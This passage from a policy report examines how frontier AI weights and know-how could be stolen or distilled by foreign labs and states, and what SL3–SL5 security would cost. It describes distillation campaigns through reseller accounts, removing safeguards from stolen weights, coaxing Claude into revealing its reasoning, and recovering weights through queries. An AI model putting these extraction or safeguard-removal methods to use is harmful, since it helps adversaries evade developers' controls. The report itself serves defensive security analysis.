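| Four fifths | 85% | 1.18 | About 1 month |

A seven-month lag would nearly disappear under the top row's assumptions and barely change under the bottom row's. A Chinese lab short of chips is likely to be nearer the bottom, and running the agents would leave it fewer chips for experiments. The lab that built the model can also use it, probably with more chips, so the gap might still widen, though less than it would have without the theft.

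The fourfold speed-up is only an assumption. If today's models help Chinese researchers only slightly more than Chinese models do, all three gains shrink towards zero. If a future model can do most of the work of an AI research team, which Anthropic considers plausible as soon as early 2027, the speed-up could be much larger, and better successors could increase it further. The case for guarding the next generation of models is therefore stronger than for guarding the present one.

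### Stealing a discovery instead

A spy might get more from a lab's results than from its model. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other federal bodies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which relies on different mathematics. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) traced the NSA's call to private disclosures by frontier labs.

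VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work and use it to make its own progress.

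Upload limits would do little to stop a thief from taking this research. But using it could require a lot of computing power, so a thief without enough chips might learn how an attack would work and still be unable to carry it out.

Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They said they were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Someone who stole the weights could remove those safeguards and ask the model to look for the weaknesses again, knowing from the public warning that there was something to find.

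A stolen discovery could stay useful for longer than a stolen model. A new way to break encryption, for example, could unlock stored messages even after the encryption is upgraded. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

But Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, which suggests that a capable lab elsewhere could do the same. If China would have found the weaknesses itself a year later, the theft only gives it that knowledge a year earlier. That year could still be very valuable if it let China read military plans while they were current.

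### How well the evidence supports each threat

The evidence is strongest for state espionage. The Russian operation used models weaker than Mythos to take complete development software for a drone's vision system and export mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone parts. A stolen frontier model would probably let a similar group work faster and would certainly make the group harder to monitor. It is uncertain how many more targets the group could break into, because its existing methods worked well.

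There is less evidence that a stolen model would help an adversary commit sabotage. In one of AISI's simulations, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model in that comparison completed it. But turning off a real power station takes knowledge of its equipment as well as a way into its network. Anthropic's misuse report includes criminals who claimed they could control the charging of electric vehicles at customers' homes after breaking into an energy company. States may want to keep such access secret until a war, so a lack of public attacks is weak evidence that they couldn't carry one out.

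An adversary could gain the most by using a stolen model to speed up its own AI research, but the evidence for this is mostly about models that don't exist yet. To estimate this gain, outsiders would need to know how much a lab's internal model speeds up its work, and how much of that speed-up would remain at a lab with fewer chips.

The claim that terrorists would gain from a stolen model has the weakest support. Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* describes biological threats as a likely future danger if labs don't add safeguards, but not as something Mythos has demonstrated. A terrorist group would also need the skill to steal a model from a lab and the equipment to run it. It is easier to imagine a more capable thief publishing the weights or losing control of its copy, after which terrorists would need only the chips and someone who knew how to use them.

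## Whether guarding weights helps when capabilities spread in other ways

Terrorists and criminals can get AI models without anyone stealing them, because some companies give their own models away. In mid-July 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised that anyone could download it by the end of the month. Labs also sell access to their best closed models, and buyers can train competing models on the answers. Researchers who change jobs take methods with them. Some people conclude that guarding the weights of a few American models is expensive and achieves little.

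### The case for openness and resilience

The best-known defence of open release is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. It began with 25 signatories, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235, including OpenAI. Google signed later. The companies concede that a developer loses control of weights by publishing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks. They also argue that the labs' weak security is a reason for openness, because closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", which leaves a country that relies on a few of them vulnerable if one fails.

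Many signatories would profit from cheap, plentiful models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, and that the letter followed reports of a renewed push in Washington to ban Chinese models. OpenAI and Google don't fit this pattern because they do sell access to closed frontier models.

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Eric Rescorla (2026) considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI, and would concentrate instead on limiting the harm that misuse does. Safeguards on closed models work modestly well, but a user who meets a refusal can turn to an open model that is already good enough for many purposes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls on governments and public institutions both to regulate how people use models and to invest in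 society's resilience.

Resilience helps however attackers obtain a model. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the AI-run hacking campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A hospital that fixes these is safer whether the attacker's model is stolen, distilled or freely available. Open weights also give some security to countries without a frontier lab, since no foreign government can withdraw a copy they have already downloaded.

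Anthropic did not sign the letter, as Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) pointed out. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Amodei opposed banning open models and agreed that they help competition, but disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily available materials, whereas building a defence would take years at best. He wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

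The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether defenders can keep up, and the answer may differ between hacking and biology. Even in hacking, Rescorla thinks attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time. If he is right, delaying the spread of these capabilities has some value even though they will spread eventually.

The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* also defends open models by citing research that found no evidence that they are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. But nobody can monitor how people use a model they have downloaded, so misuse of open models leaves researchers less evidence to find.

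### How far the open models have come

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Recent browser-engine flaws exploited to run any code the attacker likes, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
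| Attempts that completed the network attack, out of ten | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers turned off the closed models' safeguards, which a thief with the weights could also do. The table is therefore close to the right comparison for theft, though it shows a larger gap between K3 and the closed models than a paying customer would find. By this measure, stealing a leading model in July would have made a hacker much better at writing exploits.

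It would have added less for a patient attacker on a poorly defended network. An attacker with a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰), if the attempts are independent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one attempt at a similar exercise at about £65, so 20 would cost about £1,300. But the centre also found that current models are noisy attackers, so a real target might notice the first few attempts.

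The gap may have narrowed since July. According to ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3, a later model from the Chinese company Z.AI, is as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, but the site gives no test results. Chinese labs also may not keep publishing their models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models, while Washington prepared measures against Chinese AI companies. Such restrictions could slow the spread of new models, but those already released would remain available.

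### How distillation works

Distillation takes four steps:

1. A lab collects a large set of tasks, usually ones it wants its own model to do better.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, the "teacher", and saves the replies, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
3. It throws out the bad replies, often with another model as the judge.
4. It trains its own model, the "student", to produce replies like the ones that remain.

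AI companies routinely distill their own models. The dispute is over labs that secretly distill another company's model, on a huge scale, when that company forbids it. Microsoft and the other signatories defend the technique but accept legal action against unlawful extraction, and Amodei agrees with them about that.

The main official account is a joint advisory that the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency) issued in September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Many requests went through "transfer stations", resellers that hide who is asking.

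The agencies call distillation the core of these firms' development strategy. They infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, but don't estimate how good the models would have been without distillation. Their account also calls for caution because it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, even though both American models came out months after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

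Anthropic has published more precise numbers, attributing 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot. The Alibaba campaign is the largest it has measured. Outsiders can't check these attributions, although the agencies also name five of the seven labs that Anthropic accuses.

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If each exchange counts as one transcript, the operators would have passed Anthropic's 10,000-transcript minimum for a successful attack in about five minutes. Blocking 99 per cent of the traffic would still have let through 30,000 exchanges a day. The student model would probably have learned less from them, but stopping distillation altogether would take an even better filter. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another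 group.

The campaigns gave Anthropic an unexpected view of its adversaries, because Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, believed he was asking Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person. Another request exposed working logins for a Russian government database.

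### What the student learns

Good reasoning helps with almost every subject, so a student model can improve at subjects the teacher model was hardly asked about. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distilled models could help someone achieve dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the harvested exchanges contained little about either. The student doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that if the student's owner then publishes the weights, those capabilities spread beyond any one government's control.

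A lab that distills a rival's model doesn't get the model's weights, its training methods or the chips to run it. The quality of the lab's own base model limits what it can learn from the rival's outputs, and the lab has to collect new outputs when the rival releases a better model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that distillation campaigns produce models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese labs within a few months of the American frontier but can't make them equal to it.

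Kimi K3 fits that description. The three agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded version of Mythos 5. K3 still did not take full control in any of the 41 exploit tests. Perhaps Fable's safeguards blocked the answers that would have taught K3 to do so, though one model's results can't establish that.

Outsiders also can't distill a model that the lab keeps to itself. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its restricted Mythos models. For these models, the main dangers are stolen logins, stolen weights and leaked know-how.

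### Making distillation harder

Anthropic has tried to make Claude's replies less useful for training other models without making them less useful to customers. Claude shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. For Fable 5, Anthropic also began using a smaller model to shorten and reword the comments Claude makes between steps of a long task.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic tested these defences by training base models on transcripts from real use and measuring how much they improved. With the defences on, the models improved clearly less at coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. It has since made it harder for new accounts to alter the conversation that precedes Claude's reasoning, a common way of getting Claude to reveal that reasoning.

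Safeguards also discourage distillers. Z.AI tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems, then gave up and switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's leading model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards protected Fable but didn't stop the campaign, so safeguards work much better if every leading lab adopts them.

The countermeasures also harm honest users. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs* notes that important early research on reasoning built on the full reasoning that Google's Gemini showed until Google hid it, probably for fear of distillation. The three agencies recommend going further and subtly altering replies to suspected distillers. Suppose a lab has a million accounts, 5,000 of them fraudulent, and a detector that catches 95 per cent of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly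 flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag 4,750 distillers and 9,950 honest customers, who would get worse answers without knowing why.

### Why know-how is harder to contain

An upload cap can protect weights, but not an idea that fits in a sentence and that many people have in their notes and memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain such ideas. The specialists they consulted thought even amateurs had a good chance of succeeding through human spying and weaknesses in a lab's staffing and procedures. An employee can also accidentally reveal a method at a conference or a party.

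Anyone who acquires better methods stands to gain a lot. Between 2012 and 2023, such methods halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year (2^(12/8)), close to Aschenbrenner's estimate.

RAND grades the protection of know-how on a separate scale, from ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker that it uses for weights. The first two levels are mostly good security habits. At ISL3, a lab classifies its documents by sensitivity, divides its networks and runs a programme to detect disloyal insiders. ISL4 and ISL5 call for isolated, shielded workspaces, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A lab can choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights, but it can't neglect the weights, because they can reveal some of the methods used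 to produce them.

At every level from ISL2 up, the central measure is compartmentalisation, which means telling each researcher only part of what the lab knows. Suppose a lab has ten valuable methods and 1,000 researchers, each with a 0.1 per cent chance a year of leaking what they know.

| | Everyone knows all ten methods | Each method is known to a separate group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody leaks | 63% | 63% |
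| Chance that a particular method leaks | 63% | About 10% |
| What one leaker can give away | All ten methods | One method |

Leaks are as common as before, though each does much less damage. But a researcher with a problem in one group may never meet the person in another group who has solved it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more over insights than over weights.

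Strict containment would also change how the field publishes. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and Google's competitors built their businesses on it. A lab at ISL4 would have to decide whether publishing a similar paper would help an adversary more than it would help everyone else. It would probably hold back many harmless papers, and some that outsiders could have corrected or used to make models safer.

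Staff movement is harder still to control. An engineer who joins a competitor takes what she knows, even if she copies no files. A lab can limit what she learns, but to stop the transfer altogether, a government would have to restrict where she works next. Even that wouldn't contain an idea that someone elsewhere came up with independently.

### What closing one route achieves

An adversary will tend to use the quickest available route to a capability, so the value of blocking one route depends on how quick the others are. Suppose a Chinese lab could roughly match a new American model in two months by stealing its weights, six months by distillation or 12 months through its own research. Protecting the weights would then delay the lab by four months, or by ten if distillation were also blocked.

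| What the American lab protects | Quickest route left | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Theft | 2 months |
| Weights only | Distillation | 6 months |
| Access only, to stop distillation | Theft | 2 months |
| Weights and access | Own research | 12 months |

Guarding the weights delays the Chinese lab by four months, even though the capability still spreads. Stopping distillation adds no delay on its own, but it adds six more months once the weights are safe. Leaked know-how would shorten the delay in the last row, because it would speed up the Chinese lab's own research.

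In practice no protection is perfect, and an adversary that loses one route will put more effort into another. Anthropic said in August that its limits on distillation make stealing the weights more attractive. Suppose theft has a 20 per cent chance of success while distillation is available, and the delay is 2 months if theft succeeds and 6 months if it fails. The average delay is then 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.2 months. Stopping distillation would raise the delay after a failed theft to 12 months. Even if it also led China to try harder and doubled the chance of successful theft to 40 per cent, the average delay would rise to 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 12 = 8 months. Stopping distillation would shorten the average delay only if the chance of successful theft rose above 68 per cent. On these numbers, the stronger incentive to steal is a reason to strengthen both protections together rather than leave distillation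 alone.

Criminals who can neither steal weights nor run a distillation campaign have to wait until somebody publishes a good enough model. Since several of the Chinese labs accused of distillation publish their models, slowing those labs would also delay the criminals.

Users blocked by safeguards often settle for a worse alternative. Anthropic describes a platform serving life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. When Claude would refuse a biology question, the platform's developers sent it to a more permissive model, and they were using Claude again within days of a ban. A bird-flu researcher outside the United States, however, used only two of Anthropic's weaker models for his work with Claude, because safeguards on the stronger ones blocked such research. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave him mostly clerical help. Rescorla is right that determined users get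 around safeguards, but safeguards can still affect how much help those users get.

### Is the time worth its price?

A controlled experiment could show how long stopping distillation would delay the spread of capabilities. An outside team would train two copies of the same base model with the same computing power, one with a frontier model's transcripts and one without, and measure how many months of ordinary progress separated the results. Anthropic has run similar tests of its defences, but it would have to publish the full figures before anyone could convert them into months of progress.

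AISI and its American counterpart could also repeat the Kimi K3 tests on each new open model. If the gap between open and closed models widened after the labs tightened their defences, that would be some evidence that the defences worked, though tighter limits on chip exports could have the same effect. To show how long know-how stays secret, labs could wait until a method is public and then disclose when they first used it. A typical delay of three months would suggest that secrecy achieves very little, while a delay of two years would make even ISL4 restrictions look reasonable for a few important methods.

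Slowing AI research is another way to gain time. *Pacing the Frontier*, another open letter from July 2026, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies who signed it include Amodei. Slowing the leaders would also delay whatever others can steal or distil from them, but only if Chinese labs slowed down too.

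The most useful evidence would be about what defenders do during the delay that guarding weights creates. If water companies repair 5 per cent of their serious software flaws each month, a six-month delay lets them fix 30 per cent before attackers get the better model. If they repair almost nothing until someone attacks them, the delay achieves little, and the money spent guarding weights would do more good if spent on repairs.

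## What protection against state attackers takes and costs

What a lab needs to achieve such a delay depends mostly on whom it wants to keep out. It can stop criminals and dishonest employees with tools and services that any company can buy, but stopping a foreign intelligence service requires different buildings, chips and working habits, and some of what it needs doesn't exist yet.

### What changes above SL3

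At SL3, a lab still relies on ordinary equipment. Staff access the weights through software that hinders copying, and other software raises an alarm if too much data leaves. At SL4, RAND assumes the attacker knows of flaws in that software that the public may not discover for years, so the lab has to build its most important protections, such as a cap on outgoing data, into specialised hardware. It also vets its investors and occasionally tests its employees' integrity. At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, and staff may not plug in an outside device even to fix a critical fault.

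RAND's experts disagreed about much of this, but they overwhelmingly agreed on confidential computing as a next step. Encryption normally protects a file while it is stored or sent across a network. But a computer has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, and an intruder who controls the computer can then copy them. With confidential computing, the processor decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area that the rest of the machine can't read. It also sends the lab a signed record of the software it is running, so the lab can withhold the decryption key if anyone has changed that software.

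In mid-2024 RAND did not think confidential computing was ready for commercial use with AI. By 2026 the big cloud companies and chip makers were selling versions of it, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 specialists. Microsoft was working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use it for models that serve customers.

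### Inside a sealed site

The most detailed public design for SL5 is the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as a first draft in March. It covers only the measures that take years to prepare, so a lab that adopted all of them would still need a long list of more ordinary controls.

The design's outer area is a network with no connection to the outside world, where staff develop models and run experiments. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Enclaves run only code that the lab has tested and signed, so nobody can experiment in them interactively. Hardware limits the data leaving an enclave, even if nobody notices an attack. Anything too large for the limit has to leave on an encrypted drive, under guard.

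The buildings follow American rules for rooms where officials handle the most secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell, preferably without windows, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Phones and other wireless devices stay outside. Electronic equipment gives off radio signals that can reveal what it is computing, so the racks holding the weights need shielding that weakens those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

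The chips are harder to get. They must decrypt the weights internally, block the server around them from reading their memory, and encrypt whatever they send to one another. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for some of this protection, and that commercial designs aren't meant to withstand physical attacks on the chip. Chip makers have to add such features before they finalise a design, so a lab that wants them in 2029 must ask for them years earlier.

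Gekker and colleagues propose a more radical "secure weight module", which would store the weights and run the model inside one tamper-resistant case, with no general-purpose software for an intruder to exploit. Banks and other organisations already keep cryptographic keys in similar cases, but those contain fairly simple circuits, whereas this one would have to hold the equivalent of a whole AI processor. The model's answers would also reveal a little about its weights, and nobody yet has a good theory of how to limit that leak.

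A lab must also check its suppliers and their subcontractors, and inspect important components, by X-ray if necessary. Under the draft standard, it must hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for material planted to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening isn't good enough against a sophisticated adversary, so building SL5 requires a research breakthrough as well as money.

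Staff screening has five tiers. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and the upper tiers add interviews with the candidate and referees. From the third tier up, employees report foreign contacts, and from the fourth they also give notice of travel. Only people in the top tier may enter the sealed rooms without an escort, and they must go in pairs. Two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be from the top tier.

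Gekker and colleagues mention two kinds of case that ordinary hiring checks failed to prevent. A court convicted a Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and North Koreans have used stolen identities to get remote IT jobs at American companies.

### How long it would take, and how much money

The published timetables look inconsistent at first, partly because they describe different things.

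| Goal | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | About one year, with private money | Gekker and colleagues |
| SL4 | Two to three years, with private money | Gekker and colleagues |
| SL5 | At least five years, with active help from national-security agencies | Gekker and colleagues |
| The *option* of SL5 | By 2028 or 2029, then up to six months to switch it on | Thiergart and colleagues |
| An SL5 site that only runs finished models | Work could start now, with proven technology | RAND, August 2026 |

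RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), the source of the last row, describes a facility with fixed software, very limited connections and one-way data links. Training a model takes far more flexibility than this design allows, which is why RAND can call such a site feasible even though its 2024 report said that no lab could yet reach SL5.

The estimates of "2028 or 2029" and "at least five years" reflect a real disagreement, or at least different levels of optimism. At least five years from the July 2026 agenda means mid-2031 or later. Both dates are late if Anthropic is right that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, because Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a lab close to that capability.

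These estimates also come from a small group of people. Gekker contributed to the draft standard, and Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, is a senior author of the agenda. Gekker and two of the agenda's other authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI labs and could profit from some of the recommendations. They disclosed this, and RAND asked its reviewers to watch for bias.

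The best-known cost estimate is from Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a plan published by IFP. He expects full-scale SL5 facilities to need "tens of billions in funding". He doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of a large data centre, which a lab would have to pay for anyway, and no other published estimate does either.

Delaying protection probably makes it more expensive. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that companies plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centres, and that it is simpler and cheaper to include security in the original design than to add it later. If a lab finishes a large site without shielding or suitable chips, it may have to rebuild the site or stop using it for its best models. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that a coordinated effort could make some improvements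 fairly quickly.

### What it would do to research

Lost research time could cost a lab more than the building, but nobody has published a measurement of it. RAND's experts argued most about the measures that would most harm productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that a lab must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

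How much protecting the weights would slow a lab's work depends largely on how many people need direct access to them. An engineer who only wants the model's answers can get them through an interface. But people who train or adjust a model need direct access, and so do safety researchers who study its inner workings. In an enclave, each new piece of their code would have to be tested and signed before it could run. If that took overnight, a researcher who now tries five ideas a day could try only one.

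Labs would also lose some choice about where to train. An enclave has to fit in one facility, and enclaves in different places can't exchange large amounts of data over a network. A lab that wanted to train one model across several sites might have to carry updates between them on encrypted drives, perhaps once a day. Thiergart and colleagues present this idea as speculative and accept that training across sites may not be feasible.

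For similar reasons, a lab would probably use fewer cloud providers. Anthropic offers its models through three, and each would need sites that met the whole standard before it could host a protected model. Confidential computing may eventually ease this problem by letting a lab run its model on another company's machines without exposing the weights to that company. It would also address Habryka's worry about cloud companies stealing from their customers, but only once the chips stay secure even when their owner takes them apart.

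AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) compares the task with Los Alamos, where the scientists who built the atomic bomb lived with their families in a closed town. The Manhattan Project could demand this in wartime, but AI engineers today have plenty of other employers. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, predicted that top engineers told to move to rural North Dakota would "go work at a startup." In her 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart agreed that none of them would want to move to the desert.

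Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 would not require a lab's whole staff to work in a sealed facility, which he called "very, very far from what's actually being suggested". He said most lab work doesn't require the full weights, so the extreme measures would affect only small groups. That is a good answer if only the weights need protecting, but the draft standard also covers research and software that could help an adversary catch up, and it puts every access point to the isolated network in a sealed room. Anyone who develops models on that network would have to belong to the top screening tier or work under escort. The sealed room could be in San Francisco, so staff would not have to move to a remote site, but a lab might have to put hundreds of researchers through its strictest vetting.

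Many of those researchers are foreign. AI Frontiers cites a figure of nearly 50 per cent for the share of top-tier AI researchers who come from China, and suggests it might be impossible to complete background checks on a large fraction of the people such a project would want. The figure is based on where researchers took their first degree, not on a count of staff at American labs. Still, Thiergart also said that an extremely high proportion of the labs' technical staff weren't American citizens, some perhaps in posts nobody else could fill. She thought government clearances were too slow for the industry and wanted a new system open to anyone who could pass it. Her draft standard leaves open how to screen foreigners to an equivalent level.

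A lab that excluded them would lose their skills and might send them to a competitor, possibly a Chinese one. That could give an adversary more know-how than a spy would have taken.

### Unreleased models and public ones

Sealing off a model is much easier before its release. RAND's suggested SL4 limit would let about 50 GB a year leave the machines holding a 1 TB model. Plain English text takes roughly six bytes a word, so the limit would allow about 23 million words a day.

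| Who uses the model | Effect of a 50 GB annual limit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 researchers | About 23,000 words each per day |
| 100,000 AI agents doing research | About 230 words each per day |
| A public service that sends out 1 TB a day | The year's allowance runs out in 72 minutes |

The researchers would hardly notice the limit on outgoing data. The agents could still work if they did their reasoning inside the enclave and sent out only the results. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that the strongest model could send out high-level plans for experiments, which weaker models would then carry out. But the public service would need more than 7,000 times its allowance, and compressing the text would not reduce that nearly enough.

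Even a slow connection doesn't stop customers from extracting information by studying the system's answers. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract sensitive information from it, including the weights. Cryptographers know from decades of testing that a device can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it, but AI developers have no such assurance about their systems. Researchers have already recovered part of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries.

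The draft standard therefore excludes public services. RAND recommends its secure data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which have far fewer users than a chatbot serving hundreds of millions of people. For the foreseeable future, labs will have to accept weaker protection than SL5 for any model they offer to the public.

Sealing a model only until its release could still be worthwhile. In the earlier example based on Epoch AI's lag, a thief who took the model four months before release gained a useful lead of ten months, while one who took it on release day gained six. Keeping the model in a sealed site for those four months would prevent the longer lead, even if spies copied the model on release day. It would also protect the lab while it used the model for its own research. Thiergart and colleagues expect this internal use to become more valuable than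 sales to customers. If they are right, sealing off the best models will cost labs less revenue than it would now, but a lab that needs customers' money to buy its next chips may not be able to wait.

### Whether any of it would hold

Governments' own security failures give some support to the RAND experts who doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. IAPS notes that foreign hackers frequently break into even high-security government systems, and that Chinese groups have stayed hidden in important American networks for months or years. Model weights are hard to guard because the lab has to use them every day. Equipment failures and staff turnover add to the difficulty, and the defenders have to stop every attack.

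If a state had a 5 per cent chance of stealing a model's weights in any given month, its chance of succeeding at least once in two years would be 71 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁴). Two years is roughly the longest that RAND expects a stolen copy to stay near the frontier. If the lab spent billions on security and cut the monthly chance to 1 per cent, the two-year chance would still be 21 per cent.

Advocates of strong security can reply that it doesn't have to be perfect. If an equal open model appears seven months after release, and a stolen copy takes a month to get working, a theft six months after release gives the thief no lead. The chance of a theft within those six months is 26 per cent at the higher monthly rate and 6 per cent at the lower one. Each month of delay makes a stolen model less valuable, while extra layers of defence force the attacker to spend more. Even a major power can run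 only a handful of top-priority operations, so making the theft one of them means giving up something else.

Much of the technical work is meant to cause this sort of delay. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), for instance, describes a scheme that would make smuggling weights out take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Thiergart was cautious about reaching SL5 in time but had no doubt that labs could make attacks "a lot more expensive".

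This reply is convincing for most models, because they will soon be out of date. It is weaker for a model that can do AI research by itself, which is the case Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard for, because even a late theft of such a model could do lasting harm. The monthly figures are also guesses. Nevo wants the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with secret software flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' logins. The results would be much better evidence than the opinions of experts, who disagree widely.

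### Which measures need the state

Only a government can run attacks like those. In its 2024 report, RAND thought labs would probably need help from the national-security community to put every SL5 measure in place. Gekker and colleagues agree, though they think a lab can reach SL4 with private money. How much help a lab needs varies greatly by measure.

| Measure | What a lab or shared facility can do alone | What a government can add |
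|---|---|---|
| Isolated network, output cap, signed code, two-person approval | All of it | Nothing essential |
| Shielded and guarded buildings | Build and run them | Official accreditation |
| Chips that protect the weights | Order them from chip makers, preferably together with other labs | Research money and anti-tampering technology it has kept to itself |
| Encrypted links between sites | Buy two commercial devices from different makers | NSA-certified devices, available to the government and its contractors |
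| Staff screening | Disclosure forms, lawful record checks, interviews | Checks for links to foreign intelligence; legal penalties for lying |
| Realistic test attacks | Hire private testers | Secret flaws and spying techniques |
| Warning of foreign plots | Exchange reports with other labs | Intelligence and counter-intelligence |

Most of the measures that physically stop a file from leaving are in the top half of the table, where a lab needs money and patience more than official powers. A government could require all of them without learning who uses the model or deciding when the lab may release it.

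Screening staff raises harder questions about control. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of screening, which they call the strongest substitute for government clearances that a private lab could feasibly run, but they doubt it is strong enough. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely a lab can monitor its staff, so legislators might have to create an exception, as Nevo says they have for nuclear sites. Official clearances would give an agency power over careers, which worries critics of securitisation. Gekker and colleagues describe a milder option, in which the government checks people for risks such as links to foreign intelligence but doesn't issue a formal clearance. The lab could then make the final decision, though few managers would overrule an official warning that they weren't allowed to examine.

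The proposals also differ on ownership. The government would own Nevo's full-scale facilities and companies would help run them, as at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Under the draft standard, the lab keeps its own site and its own security chief certifies the building. That leaves the government with less power over the lab, but it also means the company checks its own security, and Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such a certificate among their open questions.

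## The June 2026 export-control order and what it showed

A government can control a lab's models without owning or certifying its buildings. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and by midnight the company had switched off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. The public version stayed off for almost three weeks. The episode is the clearest case so far of the US government using national-security powers on a frontier model.

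### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the NSA and several other agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director applies the label after consulting other officials. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab may not learn how its model scored.

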